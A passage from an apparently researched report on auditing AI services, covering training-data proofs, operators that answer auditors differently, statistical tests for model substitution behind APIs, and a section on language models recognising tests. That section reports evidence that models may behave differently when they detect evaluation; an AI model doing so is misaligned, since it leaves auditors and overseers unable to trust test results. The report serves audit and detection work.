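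| What the cloud company did | Blocks checked | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training data | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

To check a claim about data, the client should therefore concentrate on the blocks where data enters the model. The client should also start checking only after training has finished, so that the cloud company can't use early checks to predict which blocks the client will check later.

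AFTune protects the airline from the cloud company. The airline supplies the data, though, so to protect the public, an outside auditor would still have to inspect the bookings file and confirm that the columns about customers were missing.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training data connects a particular file to particular weights, but it can't establish that the developer described the file correctly. If someone labels a newspaper article as public-domain text, a proof based on labels won't reveal the error. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system, ZkAudit, doesn't protect against someone manipulating the data itself. Searching the contents for the newspaper's articles is safer than searching the labels, and ZkAudit could in principle search the contents without revealing the rest of the dataset.

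Searching the training data doesn't help when another model wrote it. Suppose a language model trained on the newspaper's archive writes a million questions and answers about current affairs, and a developer trains a new model on them. This data might not contain a single sentence from the newspaper, so a proof that the developer excluded every article would be valid. Yet the new model's answers might be different if the archive had never existed, so in the causal sense it may still use the archive. The auditor therefore needs evidence about how the model that wrote the data was trained, and perhaps about any model that wrote training data for that one.

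Proofs also cover only the training runs that a developer declares. A developer could train fifty models and provide a proof for one. That proof could support the claim that the weights with a certain hash came from a dataset without the archive, but not the claim that the developer has never trained on the archive. An undeclared run matters for the deployed model if it supplied the starting weights or some of the training text, or if the developer is serving the model from that run instead of the declared one. Compute accounting may reveal such a run.

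The auditor therefore has to connect the proven weights to the system that customers use. An enclave can do this by checking the hash of the model file before loading it. AFTune can instead treat each answer as a single step and recompute some of the layers that produced it. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks, because rounding errors at 16 bits could hide harmful changes. Zero-knowledge proofs can also link an answer to committed weights, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that took up to 15 minutes for one token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

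Even with that link, the proof covers only training, so the auditor still needs retrieval logs or an attested record of inputs to check what the system looks up.

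## Allowing for an operator that answers auditors differently

Most auditors of a live service have no attestation report or proof linking the service to a particular model. They send requests and study the answers, which are evidence about the deployed system only if ordinary customers would have received the same answers. Auditors may not be able to detect a difference from the answers alone, as Goyal and colleagues showed in tests with manipulated responses.

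An auditor and a customer might get different answers for several reasons. The operator might deliberately treat auditors differently, or the interface it provides for audits might run a different version of the system. The operator might also make a routine update between the test and the period the claim covers. A language model might also detect a test and behave differently, even if no one at the company intended it.

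*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions a study of Facebook's recommendations that was criticized because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. That difference alone doesn't establish an intention to mislead. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a more troubling 2025 Reuters report, according to which Meta's public ad library made scam advertising look less common to Japanese regulators than it was.

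### Comparing the answers with what the auditor expects

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider a platform that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor measures the gap between two groups' approval rates and has a prior, the set of models that someone who knows the task could reasonably expect. The platform passes the audit only if the gap is small and a model in the prior could have produced its answers. If the platform changes its answers to close the gap, it can make them less plausible under the prior.

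The auditor builds the prior from cases with known correct answers and counts a model as plausible if its error on those cases is below a limit, τ. If good models get about 15 percent of cases wrong and 25 percent of the platform's answers are wrong, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

The probability of catching an operator that makes the fewest changes needed to look fair depends on the number of cases and on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance between the auditor's correct answers and the nearest set of answers with no gap. If δ is zero, the auditor never catches the operator, because closing the gap moves the answers towards what the auditor expects. If δ equals τ, the auditor always catches it.

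This guarantee assumes that the prior includes the operator's honest model, so an auditor who sets the limit too low could accuse an honest operator. It also assumes that every plausible model is equally likely. An operator that knows the prior can always pass both checks, so the auditor must keep it private, and a public dataset offers no protection.

The researchers tested the idea on models that predicted employment from census records and models that recognised attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities. Manipulated answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap that could go undetected fell to zero for smiling, but not for the other photographic attribute or for either employment model. Good models agree closely about who is smiling, so the auditor can set a strict limit. Employment is harder to predict, so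 many different sets of answers are plausible.

Fares seem more like employment in this respect. An auditor who knows only that similar tickets cost between $180 and $260 wouldn't notice if someone removed a $6 surcharge from the audited quotes.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the operator has to answer more questions than the auditor will read:

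1. The auditor and the operator agree on a long list of cases, called the candidate set.
2. The operator runs its system on every case and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint.
3. The auditor reads the answers to a random sample of the cases, without revealing which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. To read the third entry in a table of five, the auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, encrypted so that the operator can't tell which one is the 1. The operator multiplies each number by the matching entry and adds the results, without decrypting anything. The total is the third entry, which only the auditor can decrypt.

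The operator still knows an audit is under way and which cases are on the list, but no longer learns which answers will count. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect the operator's model.

In an ordinary audit, an operator would have to change at least

(|*d*| − ε) × *n*

answers to pass, where *d* is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap and *n* is the size of the smaller group in the sample. With 400 cases split evenly, hiding one percentage point takes only two changes. When the sample is hidden, the number of changes that would let the operator pass with probability 1 − α is

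(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/α)/*n*)) × *N*,

where *d* is now the gap in the whole candidate set and *N* is the size of its smaller group. The square root is a safety margin, since a random sample may have a larger gap than the full list.

More changes give the auditor a better chance of noticing one. The auditor includes some check cases, whose ordinary answers are already known, perhaps from the public version of the service. If the operator changes a share *r* of the answers and fails to recognise each check case with probability *q*, then *k* check cases expose it with probability 1 − (1 − *qr*)ᵏ. Godinot and colleagues simulated an operator trying to hide half of its gap. These are three of their seven results, with 50 check cases:

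| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is less certain than the word "guarantee" suggests. The second formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but fewer might also be enough. In all seven simulations the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the operator removed the entire gap instead of half of it, which roughly doubled the share of changed answers. An operator willing to take a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

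Each cryptographic retrieval was fast, taking about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table, not counting preparation. The operator must also run its system on the whole candidate set, which in these experiments was twice as large as the sample.

An operator has little reason to volunteer for this protocol, so Godinot and colleagues assume that a regulator can impose it, which a journalist or a customer could not do. Even then, the protocol can't ensure that the operator treats the candidate set like ordinary requests. Attesting the model's identity addresses that problem more directly.

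### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

For language models, an auditor can send the same prompts to two interfaces and test whether one model could have produced both sets of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. The distance between interfaces *P* and *Q* is

average match within *P* + average match within *Q* − 2 × average match between *P* and *Q*.

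If both interfaces use the same model, replies from different interfaces match about as often as replies from the same interface, and the distance is close to zero. A permutation test can provide the p-value.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both the tested model and the reference model, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect changes such as watermarking or storing the weights less precisely. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

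A positive result doesn't show that a company replaced the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of the same model could differ considerably, even at a reputable provider, because they ran on different software. The test also had less than 20 percent statistical power for smaller models with less precise weights.

Another approach needs only one reply per prompt from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks that reply against replies from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models match, every rank is equally likely.

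Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 model services sold by three unofficial resellers, comparing the services' replies with a library of "fingerprints" from known models. Eleven services matched a different model from the one advertised. A matching fingerprint didn't ensure the same behaviour, however. Two resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check but got about 37 percent of medical exam questions right, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service.

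Replacing the model for only some requests is harder to detect. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each reply by how much it would surprise the advertised model:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A reply's score is the sum of its tokens' surprise, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The method adjusts for temperature, which controls how random the replies are, then counts the replies that score above 3. The researchers set the threshold by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

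The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services. When another model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. Mei and colleagues also calibrated the equality and rank tests on the same configurations, but neither test detected a 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

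| Test | What the auditor compares with | Substitutions or changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality (Gao and colleagues) | Replies from a trusted source | 77.4% (median) with 250 replies per side | 5% by design |
| Model equality, in a trial by Zhang and colleagues | The official service | 81% | 4.7% |
| Fingerprints, in the same trial | A library of known models | 95% | 3% |
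| API-TAIL, with 10% of requests substituted | The model's weights | 0 to 100% with 200 requests, depending on the substitute | At most 6.9% |

*KBF* (2026), a fingerprint based on the limits of a model's knowledge, did better still. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 services and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

These rates come from different models and different kinds of change, so they can't be used to rank the methods. An operator's honest configuration choices can also look like model substitution. In 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones, API-TAIL flagged a provider that openly adds its own standing instructions. An auditor who gets a positive result should therefore ask how the operator configured the service before alleging that it swapped the model.

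### Models that recognise a test

An identity test can't rule out that the model itself behaves differently when it is being audited. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and reported AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

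Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a model appeared to recognise the test.

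Counting how often a model's output mentions being tested can mislead an auditor. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's output did so in 16 percent of Apollo's samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or that its awareness might be less visible.

More realistic requests seem to make tests harder for models to recognize. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's reply and has a new model write another. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models identify these conversations as tests about as often as they do real traffic, unlike traditional tests. After release, OpenAI can compare its predictions with real use. Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan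 and Carroll, 2026) examined whether public ones could replace them.

This research is about safety rather than claims about data, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that suspects a test would use a customer's stored profile less. An auditor can make that suspicion less likely by modelling test requests on what customers actually write.

### Checking against ordinary use

Receipts and screenshots from real customers show what the public received, so auditors can check their own results against them. To collect these records, auditors need volunteers, consent and care with private information. A customer's fare may also differ from the auditor's because they searched at different times or from different places.

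Unannounced tests give an operator less chance to prepare. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, but independent researchers often work without giving notice. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers they were studying because doing so could have changed the services.

Repeating a test can reveal changes made to a model after an audit. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer, because even a small change to the model can alter which word is more likely. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 a year per service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an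 earlier method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning but requires access to the model's probabilities.

These checks detect a change but not the reason for it. One of the eight changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. A change can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

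To help explain a mismatch, an auditor with access to the airline's logs can compare the version and inputs recorded for test requests with those for customers' requests made at the same time.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Explanations of a mismatch that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers' records | Volunteers, consent and privacy protection | Differences in time, place or account history |
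| Unannounced tests | Realistic accounts and, for regulators, legal authority | A different version, an update or chance |
| Repeated tests | Under a dollar a year for the cheapest checks on a language model, probably more for fares | An update, a fault or deliberate manipulation |
| Comparison with internal records | Access to logs and staff time | False or missing entries |

If the audit interface quotes $214 for a flight while an ordinary account gets $220, the auditor can repeatedly send matching requests to both at the same moment to see whether the difference persists. If the logs then show version 4.2 behind the audit interface and version 4.1 behind the website, the difference in versions may explain the gap. The audit results would still describe version 4.2, but not the fares customers were paying.
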